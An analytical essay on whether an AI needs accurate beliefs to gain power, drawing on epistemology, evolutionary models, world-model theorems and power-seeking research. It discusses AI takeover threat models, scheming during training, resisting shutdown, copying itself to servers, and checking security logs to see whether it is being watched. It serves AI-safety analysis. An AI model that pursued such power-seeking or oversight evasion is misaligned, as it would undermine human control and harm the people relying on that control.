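The philosopher Alvin Plantinga gave the best-known example of a false belief that leads to successful action. In *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993), he imagines Paul, a prehistoric hominid who meets a tiger. Paul thinks the tiger is a big friendly cat and wants to pet it. He also believes the best way to pet a tiger is to run away from it, so he runs and survives. Natural selection acts on the running, and Paul runs as well as someone who fears the tiger. Plantinga argued in *An Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism* (2000) that people who believe blind evolution produced their minds therefore have reason to doubt that their faculties are reliable.

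Paul fails by his own standards. He wants to pet a tiger, but his belief about what running would achieve is false, so he never gets to, as Mellor and Bradley's rule implies. He survives because his strange desire happens to cancel out his false belief. The example therefore shows that an agent can produce an important result without understanding or wanting it. Similarly, humanity could lose control of something to an AI system that had no accurate idea of what it was doing.

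The cancelling is fragile, though. It breaks down if we change Paul's situation or what he wants:

| Change to the story | Someone who fears tigers | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| The tiger corners him beside a fire | Grabs a burning branch | Has no reason to keep the tiger away |
| He is tired and doesn't feel like petting anything | Runs | Stays where he is |
| His daughter is walking towards the tiger | Calls her back | Sees nothing to worry about |

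One could patch each of these with another false belief, for instance that tigers enjoy having burning branches waved at them. But every new situation needs another false belief that produces the right action. If Paul had them all, "petting" would play the same part in his life that escaping plays in ours. A follower of Ramsey would then say that Paul has the true belief that running away will get him away from the tiger.

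Stephen Law draws a related distinction in *new draft plantinga paper* (2009), a draft on his blog. He grants that evolution might well have given us certain false beliefs that combine with certain desires to produce adaptive behaviour, but denies that it would probably have given us unreliable *mechanisms* for forming beliefs. An innate error about tigers can be harmless for as long as tigers and Paul's desires stay the same, but a mechanism that keeps producing new errors would be harmless only if those errors also happened to produce adaptive behaviour. Strategic competence has to hold up in a changing world, where we should expect Paul's false beliefs to stop producing successful action.

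Stephen Stich went further than Plantinga, arguing in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990) that truth is not what a reasoner should value. In his example, Harry correctly believes that his flight leaves at 7:45, catches it, and dies when it crashes. If he had thought it left an hour later, he would have lived. This example is not very convincing on its own. Harry also falsely believed that the plane would land safely, and correcting that belief would have saved him too. And generally being wrong about departure times would not have helped him live longer.

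Stich's deeper argument starts from the claim that a mental state is true or false only under some scheme that assigns it a meaning. Many schemes are possible, and a state that is false under the usual one might be "true\*" under another. Stich asks why anyone should prefer truth to truth\*, and proposes judging ways of thinking by whether they get people what they value. I don't know of a quick answer, but the argument weakens premise 2 less than one might expect. Whichever scheme we choose, the agent's internal states still have to vary with the facts that determine whether its actions work. A sceptic could restate the premise in those terms, without the word "truth".

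### The burglar who keeps looking

Timothy Williamson's *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) gives a modern version of Socrates's remark about opinions running away. A burglar spends all night ransacking a house, although he is more likely to get caught the longer he stays. Williamson's explanation is that the burglar *knew* there was a diamond in the house. Suppose he had merely believed it, because somebody told him there was a diamond under the bed, when the only diamond was in a drawer in the study. His belief that the house contained a diamond would still have been true, but he would probably have looked under the bed, found nothing and gone home. He is therefore more likely to search all night if he knows there is a diamond than if he merely has a true belief that there is one.

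This matters a good deal for a long project. Obstacles test the reasons behind a belief, so an agent whose true beliefs rest on false reasons will tend to abandon a good plan at the first setback. This gives premise 2 some support that Plato's example of the road to Larissa does not, because the guide never meets an obstacle.

It is less clear that the burglar needs knowledge. In *Williamson on Knowledge and Psychological Explanation*, Magnus and Cohen (2003) discuss another of Williamson's examples, in which a visitor knocks and you pretend to be out. Williamson says the visitor is more likely to take offence if he knows you are in, because your silence won't change his mind. Magnus and Cohen reply that a true belief that will survive scrutiny explains his offence just as well. The same reply seems to work for the burglar, who will still be searching at dawn if his belief is sturdy enough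 to survive finding nothing under the bed.

McGlynn (2008), in *Does Knowing Figure Ineliminably in Causal Explanations?*, objects that Williamson simply assumes that any state short of knowledge must make a difference to behaviour in some possible case. McGlynn considers a burglar whose belief is confident, true and not based on false reasons, but unsafe, meaning that he could easily have been wrong. He can't see why this burglar would leave any earlier than one who knew. A commenter on his post answered that an unsafe belief is always unsafe for some specific reason, and that most such reasons could affect what happens during the burglary.

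An agent can persist in acting on a false belief. A stubborn burglar who wrongly believes there is a diamond in a house will search it all night. He gains nothing, but he leaves the same mess as if the diamond had been there.

### Whether fitness beats truth

Some evolutionary theorists claim that accuracy is a positive disadvantage. Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist, holds that our senses hide the real world from us in the way a computer's desktop hides what is happening on the hard drive. He and his co-authors support this with a theorem. Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, consider an animal choosing between two sensory signals (call them smells), each of which could come from any of three foods:

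| Food | Share of all food | Chance of smell A | Chance of smell B | Fitness value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 20 |
| Middling | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| Poorest | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |

The "Truth" strategy identifies the most probable food for each smell and compares those two foods. Smell A most probably comes from the middling food and smell B from the poorest, so Truth chooses A. The "Fitness-only" strategy averages the values of all three foods, weighted by each food's probability given the smell. The average is 5 for smell A and 6.6 for smell B, which is higher because B has a one-in-five chance of coming from the best food, so Fitness-only chooses B and does better than Truth.

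The theorem generalises this. If an organism has *n* distinct sensory states, and we consider all possible fitness functions and prior probabilities, Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth with a probability of at least

*(n − 3) / (n − 1)*

That is one third for an organism with four sensory states and about 98% for one with 100. In a very large population, a dominant strategy eventually drives the other to extinction.

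I read this result as calibrated probabilities beating overconfident guesses, so it is less of a problem for premise 2 than it seems. Prakash and colleagues assume that both strategies have the correct prior probabilities and fitness values. Fitness-only wins because its estimate of a one-in-five chance is right. If it had put the chance at one in a hundred, it would have chosen smell A too. The losing strategy's mistake is to act as though its best guess were certain, which is more like hallucinating than tracking the truth.

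Hoffman's group also simulated organisms that could perceive the world in only a few categories, and evolution favoured categories that grouped things by payoff. Those organisms had only one task. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, show why this matters with the example of a frog that lays its eggs in moderately salty pools. If laying eggs were its only task, the frog could manage with two percepts, "good" and "bad", where "bad" covers both fresh and very salty water. But if it also eats larvae that live in fresh water, it will often go hungry, because it can't tell fresh pools from very salty ones.

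To test the idea, Berke and colleagues simulated agents that saw each of 11 quantities of a resource as either red or green. They counted a colour scheme as accurate if a single cutoff separated the red quantities from the green ones. Agents with higher payoffs had more offspring, which inherited the scheme with occasional mutations. The researchers varied the number of tasks, each with its own rule for which quantities gave the highest payoffs, and ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each number. With one task, an accurate scheme was the most common at the end of only 8% of simulations. That share was 12% with five tasks, first passed half at 200, and reached 97% with 2,000.

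These results depend on the agents being unable to change their colour scheme to suit the task. Berke and colleagues think human vision is similarly inflexible, since knowing that something is an optical illusion doesn't make the illusion go away, but they admit that this is controversial. An animal that could switch to a different set of useful fictions for every goal would not be under the same pressure to perceive accurately. The agents also always know which task they face, and "accurate" here means only that their two colours get the order of the quantities right.

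Still, the direction of the effect makes sense, and other work supports it. *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception* (Angelucci et al.) argues that in a changing environment, picking up apparently useless information increases fitness, at least up to a point. Formal theorems about the world models of agents with many goals also support it. An agent that wanted power because power serves many goals would be more like the frog that needs to eat than the one that only lays eggs.

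### When overconfidence pays

Overestimating its own strength may help an agent compete for resources. *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009) models two individuals who can each claim a resource worth *r*. If only one claims it, that individual gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, each loses *c*, and the stronger one gets the resource. Neither can judge the other's strength accurately. In the simplest version of the model, each overestimates or underestimates it by a fixed amount, with equal probability.

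Suppose my strength is 6, yours is 5, and we each misjudge the other's strength by 2. I see you as a 3 or a 7. If I judge my own strength correctly, I back down half the time from a contest I would have won. If I overestimate myself by 2, I think I am an 8 and never back down. But overconfident individuals also start some fights they lose. If you overestimated yourself by 2, you would think you were a 7, see me as a 4 or an 8, and challenge me half the time, even though I am stronger.

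Whether selection favours overconfidence depends on the ratio of the resource's value, *r*, to the cost of a fight, *c*. In the simple version of the model, if the ratio is above 1.5, the only stable population is one in which everyone is overconfident by exactly the size of the error. If it is below one third, underconfidence prevails. In between, overconfident and underconfident individuals can coexist, and an unbiased population is stable only if errors are small enough. If errors instead follow a bell curve, overconfidence prevails above a ratio of about 0.7 and underconfidence below it, so unbiased individuals survive only at exactly that ratio. Larger errors favour larger biases in both directions.

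So a false belief can guide action and still benefit the believer, even against rivals with accurate beliefs. But the error helps only up to a point. Johnson and Fowler found that moderately overconfident individuals always beat infinitely overconfident ones, who claim everything. The benefit is also an average over many contests, most of which an individual could survive losing. For an AI system that humans would shut down after one failed grab for power, *c* would be very high, and overconfidence would help only if the prize were large enough to match. Even where overconfidence doesn't help, an overconfident system would make more attempts than an accurate one.

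### Aum Shinrikyo

Real groups can hold wildly false beliefs and still be fairly competent. Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious movement led by Shoko Asahara, who claimed supernatural powers and taught that an apocalyptic war was coming. It attracted thousands of followers, including trained scientists, ran businesses, bought land abroad and built a secret weapons programme. In June 1994 its members released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto, killing eight people. In March 1995 they released it on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands.

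A false belief *steers* an action if the agent would have acted differently without it. Most false beliefs steer very little of what a person does. Someone who is wrong about the age of the Earth can still catch a train. Asahara's prophecy steered Aum mostly by changing his followers' aims, since it gave them a reason to want weapons. It had little effect on their beliefs about practical matters, such as how to register a company or when a subway line would be crowded. Those beliefs were often accurate enough to act on, and when they weren't, his followers quickly found out.

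Aum did much worse when its false beliefs were about what its actions would achieve. Asahara and 24 followers ran for parliament in 1990, and all lost. The group tried several times to spread disease, but none of these attempts is known to have hurt anyone. Its leaders expected a police raid and hoped the subway attack would disrupt it, but the police raided Aum's premises two days later and arrested Asahara that May. Aum expected to survive the end of the world and build a new society, but it never governed anything beyond its own compounds.

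Premise 2 is most plausible for an agent's beliefs about how to achieve its goals. An agent can be wrong about many other things without becoming less capable, and a false belief about the goals themselves can make it more dangerous.

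## How accurate an agent with many goals must be

Premise 2 looks strongest when it is about an agent's information on the consequences of its own actions. Since 2024, computer scientists have proved several theorems about how much of this information a competent agent must have. These theorems are the best formal support for the premise. However, they require something narrower than a general ability to tell true from false, and the main one describes a simplified world in which the agent can recover from any mistake.

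The idea is much older than these proofs. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". People still quote the title as if it were an established fact, but Conant and Ashby proved something weaker. Under several strong assumptions, a good regulator responds to each state of the system in a fixed way, but the response can be the same for every state. For example, a brick is a good regulator of a door that should stay open, but it would be odd to call the brick a model of the door.

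### The theorem

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove something closer to the claim in Conant and Ashby's title. Their world has a finite number of states and actions, and a table gives the probability, *P*, that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The agent can always see which state it is in, the probabilities never change, and it is possible to get from any state to any other.

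The simplest goal is to reach some state, either on the next step or eventually. Goals can also form sequences, and an agent can have a choice between sequences. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a faulty machine or find an engineer and report the fault. Every step of the repair must succeed, so a good robot compares its chance of completing them all with its chance of finding an engineer. The *depth* of a goal, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

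For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − *δ*) times the best chance any agent could have. If *δ* is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this one must succeed at least 72%. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works, how it was trained, or whether its preferences are rational.

They prove that anyone who can see how such an agent responds to different goals can work out every probability in the table, with an error of at most

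*√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )*

The agent's behaviour therefore contains an approximate model of its world, even if nobody built a model into the agent and no part of it looks like one.

### Reading a model off an agent's choices

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, and each push opens it with probability 0.3. To meet its goal, the robot must first press a green or red button and then push the door ten times. It succeeds if it pressed green and *at most k* pushes open the door, or if it pressed red and *more than k* do. The robot has to choose a button before it pushes the door, so its choice shows which result it treats as more likely.

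Red is the better bet when *k* is 0, because ten pushes will almost certainly open the door at least once, and green is certain to win when *k* is 10. An ideal robot switches from red to green when *k* reaches 3, because the chance of at most two openings is 38% and the chance of at most three is 65%. An observer can infer from the switch that the door opens on about three in ten pushes, without asking the robot.

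The observer's estimate is less precise when the robot is less competent. If *δ* is 0.5, the robot may choose the worse bet as long as that bet is at least half as likely to win as the better one. This is the case when *k* is 2 or 3, so the robot might switch at 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4. More pushes would make the estimate more precise, because the share of successes in a long run is usually closer to the true probability. The bound therefore gets tighter as goals get deeper.

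Some examples show how the bound behaves:

| True probability *P* | Goal depth *n* | Permitted shortfall *δ* | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

The agent with goals of depth 1,001 may have only a tenth of the best possible chance of success, but its behaviour must contain more precise information than that of the agent with nine-tenths of the best possible chance on goals of depth 11. So if the tasks are long and an agent sometimes succeeds, a high failure rate is not good evidence that it has a poor model.

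In the last row, the error of 0.02 is twice the probability itself, so an agent can meet the standard while treating a one-in-a-hundred event as impossible. Richens and colleagues point out that such agents need to learn only the more common transitions. With the same *δ*, goals would need a depth of 1,585 to guarantee an estimate of the 1% chance to within half a percentage point. An agent could be fairly competent at long tasks without having learned that one of its usual actions sets off an alarm one time in a hundred.

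### Agents that look one step ahead

The bound is useless for agents that pursue only immediate results, and Richens and colleagues prove that no better method would help. Their second theorem shows that even if an agent is optimal at every goal it could reach with its next action, nobody can deduce anything about any individual probability in the table from its choices.

A one-step agent only has to know which action is best. If one button opens a door 90% of the time and another opens it 60% of the time, the agent should press the first. It should do the same if the figures are 9% and 6%. If all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal, so we can learn nothing from its choices. But an agent that must choose between sequences of actions, such as a long repair and a search for an engineer, has to know roughly how likely each step is to work.

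The theorem concerns the goals an agent can reach, whatever its developers trained it to predict. A language model predicts one token at a time, but if it can complete many different fifty-step tasks in a loop with a command line, it isn't a one-step agent in the relevant sense, and the result about one-step agents doesn't cover it. TechTalks relied on something like the opposite view when it called guessing the next word insufficient for taking over the world.

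Richens and colleagues also tested their method on simulated agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned about this world by moving through it at random for 500 to 10,000 steps. The researchers then recovered each agent's probabilities from its choices alone. With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked well on average.

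This is encouraging for anyone who wants to extract a model from an imperfect agent. It is weaker evidence that competent agents must develop one, because these agents planned with an explicit model from the start.

### Agents that randomise and agents that cannot see everything

The theorem applies only to agents that always respond to the same situation in the same way. This is a serious restriction, because language models usually choose their tokens partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves a version without this restriction, but it holds only if *δ* is below one half.

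An agent that knows nothing about the sticky door can toss a fair coin to choose between the green and red buttons. Exactly one of the two bets would win, so the coin gives it a 50% chance, which is at least half of the best possible chance, whatever the door is like. An agent that may randomise can therefore satisfy *δ* = 0.5 on these bets with no information, so the last three rows of the table do not apply to it. The error bound is also larger. With *P* = 0.5, depth 101 and *δ* = 0.1, the original bound is 0.07 and Cifuentes's is 0.12.

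Cifuentes also shows that simpler bets are enough for agents that don't randomise. These bets can take the form "the door opens *r* times in a row, or else it stays shut *s* times in a row". This partly answers the objection that a useful agent might be hopeless at strange goals about counting door openings. The simpler goals are still strange, but an agent needs to be good at far fewer of them.

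His extension to agents with limited sight is odder, because it covers even a world in which every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals still refer to the true states, and that after first choosing a button, the agent can succeed by moving at random. It needs its knowledge only to choose the button, and it can reach a goal without ever knowing it. If the goals instead concerned what the agent *observes*, an agent in this world could be optimal without knowing any of the true probabilities.

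In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) handles that case with bets about future observations. Suppose two corridors look identical, but the door on the left leads outside in one and to a guard in the other. To bet well on what it will see behind the door, an agent has to remember how it got to the corridor. More generally, Nayebi proves that the agent's memory must distinguish two histories if they call for opposite bets and the odds are far enough from even. He assumes only that the agent does well on average, whereas Richens and colleagues assume that it does well at every goal.

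How often a competent agent can be wrong depends heavily on the odds. If the likelier side of a bet wins 75% of the time and the agent falls 5% short of the best possible success rate, it backs the wrong side 7.5% of the time. If the likelier side wins only 51% of the time, an agent could back the wrong side every time and fall only 4% short. An agent therefore needs hardly any accuracy about close calls to be competent.

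Another of Nayebi's results concerns the difference between discrimination and calibration. An agent can place every even-money bet correctly by knowing only which side is likelier, so an observer can't tell from its choices whether that side has a 60% or a 90% chance. To recover the actual probabilities, the observer has to offer the agent the same bet at many different odds. An agent needs calibration when it has to weigh one uncertain plan against another.

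### When the world changes

These theorems assume fixed probabilities, but a strategically competent agent has to cope with a changing world. An earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), covers agents that can cope with changes and sets a stricter requirement for them.

A forecaster who has noticed that storms follow a drop in a barometer's needle predicts storms well until somebody pushes the needle down. To predict correctly even then, she has to know that low pressure causes both the falling needle and the storm, and that the needle has no effect on the weather. A *causal model* contains this kind of information. It describes which events tend to occur together and what would happen if someone interfered with one part of the system.

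Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes good decisions under a very large set of such interferences. They prove that its decisions are enough to reconstruct a causal model of everything that affects its success. The reconstruction is exact if the decisions are optimal, and if they fall slightly short, the error grows in proportion to the shortfall. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to make good decisions. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. To assess them well without experimenting on them, she must know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms.

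The proof assumes that the agent is told what has changed, though an agent that didn't need to be told would need at least as much knowledge. The theorem also holds only for "almost all" environments, the exceptions being those where the numbers cancel out exactly. A more important restriction is that the agent's decision cannot influence the environment it is trying to predict. This fits a doctor sorting patients by risk, but not an agent changing the world. Richens and Everitt expected that others could lift this restriction, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper whose title describes a result for agents "even under mediation", the technical term for decisions that work through the environment.

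Richens and colleagues compare the two theorems and point out that an agent pursuing new goals in an unchanged world only has to predict what will follow each action. To cope with a changed world, it must also know which features of the present situation cause which others. So an agent might be good at a wide range of tasks in its usual surroundings and still fail when those surroundings change.

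### How far this supports premise 2

These results support the sceptics. Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to handle a wide range of real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, and they doubt that long-term plans can be reliable in domains too complex or unpredictable to model. If language models lack the information that such a model contains, no engineering around them will produce a general agent.

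Conversely, if an agent succeeds at a wide range of long tasks, we should conclude that it has the information, even if it invents court rulings. LeCun could reply that an agent uses his kind of world model to plan before it acts. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that researchers use the term "world model" for many things, from video generators to the implicit knowledge in a policy. Richens and colleagues prove only that the information exists in the agent's behaviour. They say they haven't shown that the agent plans with it, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

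That matters for premise 2, which sceptics usually support with examples of false sentences. A cyclist's movements contain a lot of information about balance, but most cyclists would answer wrongly if asked how to steer out of a fall. Similarly, an agent could satisfy every condition of these theorems and still say false things about its environment. The theorems require its actions to vary with the facts, and this applies to its statements only if it makes them to pursue its goals.

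They also cover only agents that are competent at *many* goals. A takeover is a single outcome, and an agent could in principle reach it with a narrow set of well-rehearsed actions, just as a simulated frog with one task could manage with two crude percepts. But few people think there is one fixed routine for taking over the world, and an agent without one would have to solve many different problems.

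A bigger gap is the assumption that every state can be reached from every other, which means the agent can always go back and try again. A takeover is by definition something humans cannot undo, and a permanent shutdown is just as final for the agent. The proof also relies on goals that repeat the same transition dozens of times. A first attempt to seize control may have no second, so the theorem doesn't show that a competent agent must know how likely the attempt is to work. An agent could be excellent at everything it can practise and still badly misjudge its chances of taking over.

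The theorems also don't cover opponents. A guard with fixed habits could be treated as part of the environment, like the sticky door. But the main theorem assumes fixed probabilities, and a security team that studies an intruder and adapts will change them. Adversaries may also plant false information. An agent facing such opponents presumably needs more than these theorems require, but the theorems don't establish how much more.

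### Errors that make no difference

Even a planner that uses an explicit model can tolerate many mistakes in it. Christopher Grimm and colleagues made this precise in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They call two models *value equivalent* if the agent calculates the same values for its options using either one, even if the models make different predictions about what will happen.

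Suppose a delivery robot takes a lift that stops at the second floor 70% of the time and at the third floor 30% of the time. If the robot earns a reward of 10 for leaving its parcel on either floor, taking the lift is worth 10 whatever the probabilities are. A model that always predicts the third floor is false, but it is value equivalent to the true model for this task.

Suppose the robot must also deliver a second parcel, this one to the third floor. The lift is worth 3 for this task, but the false model values it at 10. If the alternative is a staircase worth 5, the robot will wrongly take the lift. Taking the lift is the right choice if the staircase is worth only 2, even though the model is wrong about both the lift's value and the floor. In practice, then, a model needs to be right only where an error would change a decision, which is a weaker condition than value equivalence.

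A well-known example of this approach is MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned to play chess, Go and shogi at a superhuman level without being told the rules. Its developers trained its internal model to predict rewards, good moves and who would win, but not what the board would look like.

Value equivalence is consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues. Grimm and colleagues show that as an agent has to evaluate more strategies for more purposes, fewer models remain value equivalent to the true one, until only the true model is left. The robot's second parcel was enough to rule out the false model of the lift. Carlsmith worries about agents that want power because it helps with a wide variety of objectives. Such agents could make comparatively few harmless errors, though they could still be wrong about anything that affects none of those objectives.

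### Whether an agent would correct its own mistakes

An agent whose errors affect its decisions has a reason to correct them. In "On the Principle of Total Evidence" (1967), the statistician I. J. Good proved that if evidence is free, no agent that maximises expected value expects to lose by looking at it before making a decision. The agent expects to gain if there is some chance that the evidence would change its decision for the better.

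For example, suppose an agent needs disk space and is thinking of deleting a folder. Deleting it is worth 10 if a backup exists and −100 if there is none, and leaving it alone is worth 0. The agent could first check whether there is a backup. The value of checking depends on how confident the agent already is:

| Agent's confidence that a backup exists | Expected value without checking | Expected value with a free check | Value of the check |
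|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 (keeps the folder) | 9 | 9 |
| 99% | 8.9 (deletes it) | 9.9 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 9.89 (deletes it) | 9.99 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 10 (deletes it) | 10 | 0 |

All these figures are the agent's own estimates, which is the weak point in the argument. Suppose that backups exist in only 70% of the cases where the agent is 99.9% sure of one. Deleting without checking then loses 23 on average, and checking first gains 7, so the check is worth 30. But the agent values the check at 0.1, and will skip it if checking reduces the payoff by even 0.2. Good's theorem gives an agent a reason to correct the errors it suspects, but hallucinations are confident errors, so the agent is least likely to investigate them.

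Self-correction therefore depends on calibration as well as discrimination. An agent as overconfident as Claude Haiku 3 was about its lifespan guesses would skip many checks it should make. Its developers could work around this by making the surrounding program always look for a backup before deleting anything, so that the agent would benefit from the evidence without suspecting that it was wrong.

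Gathering evidence can also be risky. An agent that searches a company's security logs to find out whether anyone is watching it may alert the people who are. The theorem also assumes that the agent draws the right conclusions from what it sees, and a model that misreads its search results violates that assumption. If someone has tampered with the evidence and the agent trusts it, consulting that evidence can leave the agent worse off than before.

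Good's agent values the truth because it wants to get something done in the world. Some other agents would falsify their own observations if they could. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined giving a highly intelligent agent a *delusion box*, a device that lets it replace what its sensors report with anything it likes. An agent that wants to maximise a reward signal would set the box to report the maximum reward for ever. An agent whose goal is defined by what it observes would use the box too. So would an agent that wants its predictions to come true, since the box can make its observations perfectly predictable. Of the four types they considered, only the agent that seeks knowledge would have no lasting use for the box, because it can't learn anything from observations it has made up.

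An agent whose goals are about the world has no reason to use the box. If it wants a real diamond and has a reasonably good model of the box, it can predict that using the box would give it only a picture of a diamond. But developers mostly train agents on signals such as scores and ratings, so it is not obvious which kind of goal the agents end up with.

An agent that prefers false inputs can still have true beliefs. The reward-seeking agent uses the box because it correctly predicts what the box will do, much as someone who puts on a virtual-reality headset knows that what they see isn't real. Such an agent may not be harmless, even if it loses interest in most of the world. Ring and Orseau considered what happens if the outside world can alter the agent's code, and concluded that under reasonable assumptions the reward-seeking agent would behave exactly like an agent whose only aim is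 to survive. It would not need to know the truth about most things, but it would need to be right about anyone who might switch it off.

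## Pursuing power and gaining it

Premise 2 is about whether an attempt to gain power would succeed. Whether an agent tries depends on what it believes its actions will lead to, and those beliefs can be false.

### Why many goals favour power

The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that certain intermediate aims help with almost any final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the idea in 2012. His list of such aims, as Hadshar gives it, includes staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged and acquiring resources. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine whose goal has nothing to do with power. It sets out to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, and turns the whole planet into computing hardware to do so.

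Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define an agent's power in a situation as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. Suppose each end state is worth a random amount between 0 and 1 to the agent. An agent that can reach only one end state gets 0.5 on average. If it can choose the best of two, it averages 0.67, and with four it averages 0.8. An agent with more options therefore has more power.

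Their main theorems compare actions that leave more options open with actions that leave fewer. Suppose Pac-Man can turn left and die at once, or turn right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to death, the cherry and the apple. Death has the highest value in two of them, and one of the fruits does in the other four. Staying alive is therefore the better choice under most of these goals, although none of them is about survival.

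Turner and colleagues' theorems cover only optimal agents in finite worlds that they can observe completely, and today's AI agents are far from optimal. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) dropped the requirement that agents be optimal. They call a way of making decisions *retargetable* if changing its settings, such as the goal, can redirect it from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. If each setting that leads to the smaller set can be changed into four different settings that lead to the larger one, with no overlaps, then at least four times as many settings lead to the larger set.

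One of their examples is the first move in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player can go down or make one of four other moves. The four-to-one ratio holds both for an agent that always picks the move with the highest reward and for one that has to learn the rewards by trial and error and can get them wrong. It does not hold for an agent that goes down regardless of its goal.

Some agents are too incompetent for these results to apply. DQN, an early algorithm for learning Atari games, explored so poorly that it never left the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no choice of reward could direct it to the rest of the temple. Turner and Tadepalli thought the agents of 2022 were harmless for a similar reason, since they could not learn anything as complicated as resisting shutdown. This supports the sceptics to some extent, because a learner that never discovers a plan will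 never try it. But an agent built on a language model doesn't have to discover its plans by chance. Its training data includes many accounts of people escaping, and it can attempt something it has never managed to do.

### Options an agent only thinks it has

The theorems are about outcomes an agent can actually reach. But an agent chooses among the options it *believes* it has, and we can count those the same way.

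Suppose an agent believes that action A keeps four of five end states open and action B leads only to the fifth. If each end state is equally likely to be its favourite, it will pick A for four goals in five. It will do so even if A is actually a dead end. For example, the agent might believe that copying itself to a certain server will let it carry on working, when the server is a trap set by the security team.

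| | Picks A | Reaches its favourite end state |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps four end states open, and the agent knows it | 80% | 100% |
| A is a dead end, but the agent believes it keeps four open | 80% | 20% |
| A is a dead end, and the agent knows it | 0% | 20% |

The false belief makes the agent fail but has no effect on how often it tries. The agent doesn't need much confidence in A. If it cares only about its favourite end state and B can't lead there, it will prefer A even if it thinks A has only a 1% chance of leading there.

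The agent does need some beliefs about what its actions will lead to, and they must last long enough to act on, because a model that changed its mind at every step would not pursue anything for long. But this is a much lower standard than reliably telling true from false, and someone with a completely mistaken view of the world can meet it.

### How strong the convergence is

The four-in-five figure depends on every end state being equally likely to be the favourite. If training makes B's end state the favourite nine times in ten, the agent will pick A only one time in ten. Turner and colleagues count goals without weighing how likely each one is, and they acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good goal. They add that it may be hard to find goals that don't reward harmful power-seeking.

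The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that the case for existential risk needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, and that none of the leading defences, including the theorems, establishes it. Human behaviour illustrates the gap between the weak and strong versions. A million dollars would help most of us with most of our goals, but very few of us rob banks to get it. Even if power is useful for nearly every goal, the drawbacks of getting it can outweigh the benefits. An agent that wants some power may also have no reason to disempower humanity. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a similar objection about self-preservation. Even if staying switched on helps with many goals, the conclusion that AI systems will be catastrophically hard to shut down requires strong further premises.

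*The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, uses decision theory to argue that if we pick an agent's desires at random, rationality biases it towards certain choices but doesn't guarantee that it will make them. Some of these biases are the ones people worry about, such as a bias towards preserving its own desires and towards choices that leave more choices for later. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) notes that, according to other critics, agents with different goals may naturally use different strategies.

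Tarsney (2025) concludes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the convergence claim is at least partly true but may not predict much, because we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. *The Veto Variable* replies to Gallow that some incentives don't depend on how we pick the goals, but it concedes that such an argument gives "an incentive, not a prediction".

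These objections are good reasons not to infer from the theorems alone that AI systems will seek power. But they don't support premise 2, because none of them depends on the agent being inaccurate. An agent that is biased towards keeping its options open has that bias whether or not it is right about its options. And if Tarsney is correct about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, an agent that wrongly thinks it has such a chance would presumably reason the same way.

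### False beliefs and the standard story

People who worry about AI takeover have mostly focused on systems that aren't confused. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether an AI system might perform well in training in order to gain power later, which he calls *scheming*. He put the probability at about 25% for goal-directed systems that are sophisticated enough to scheme, if developers train them with ordinary methods. In the most common version of this scenario, the system performs well so that training won't change its goals.

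Carlsmith also considers a version in which the system wrongly believes that playing along with training will protect its goals. Training will change them whatever it does, but training also reinforces the belief because it improves the system's performance. This is "not the standard story," he writes, because people usually assume that dangerous AI systems will have accurate models of the world and rational strategies. He adds that anyone whose argument relies on an AI's false beliefs should keep track of that. The mistake can make the system less dangerous. A system that wants paperclips might play along throughout training and come out wanting high scores instead.

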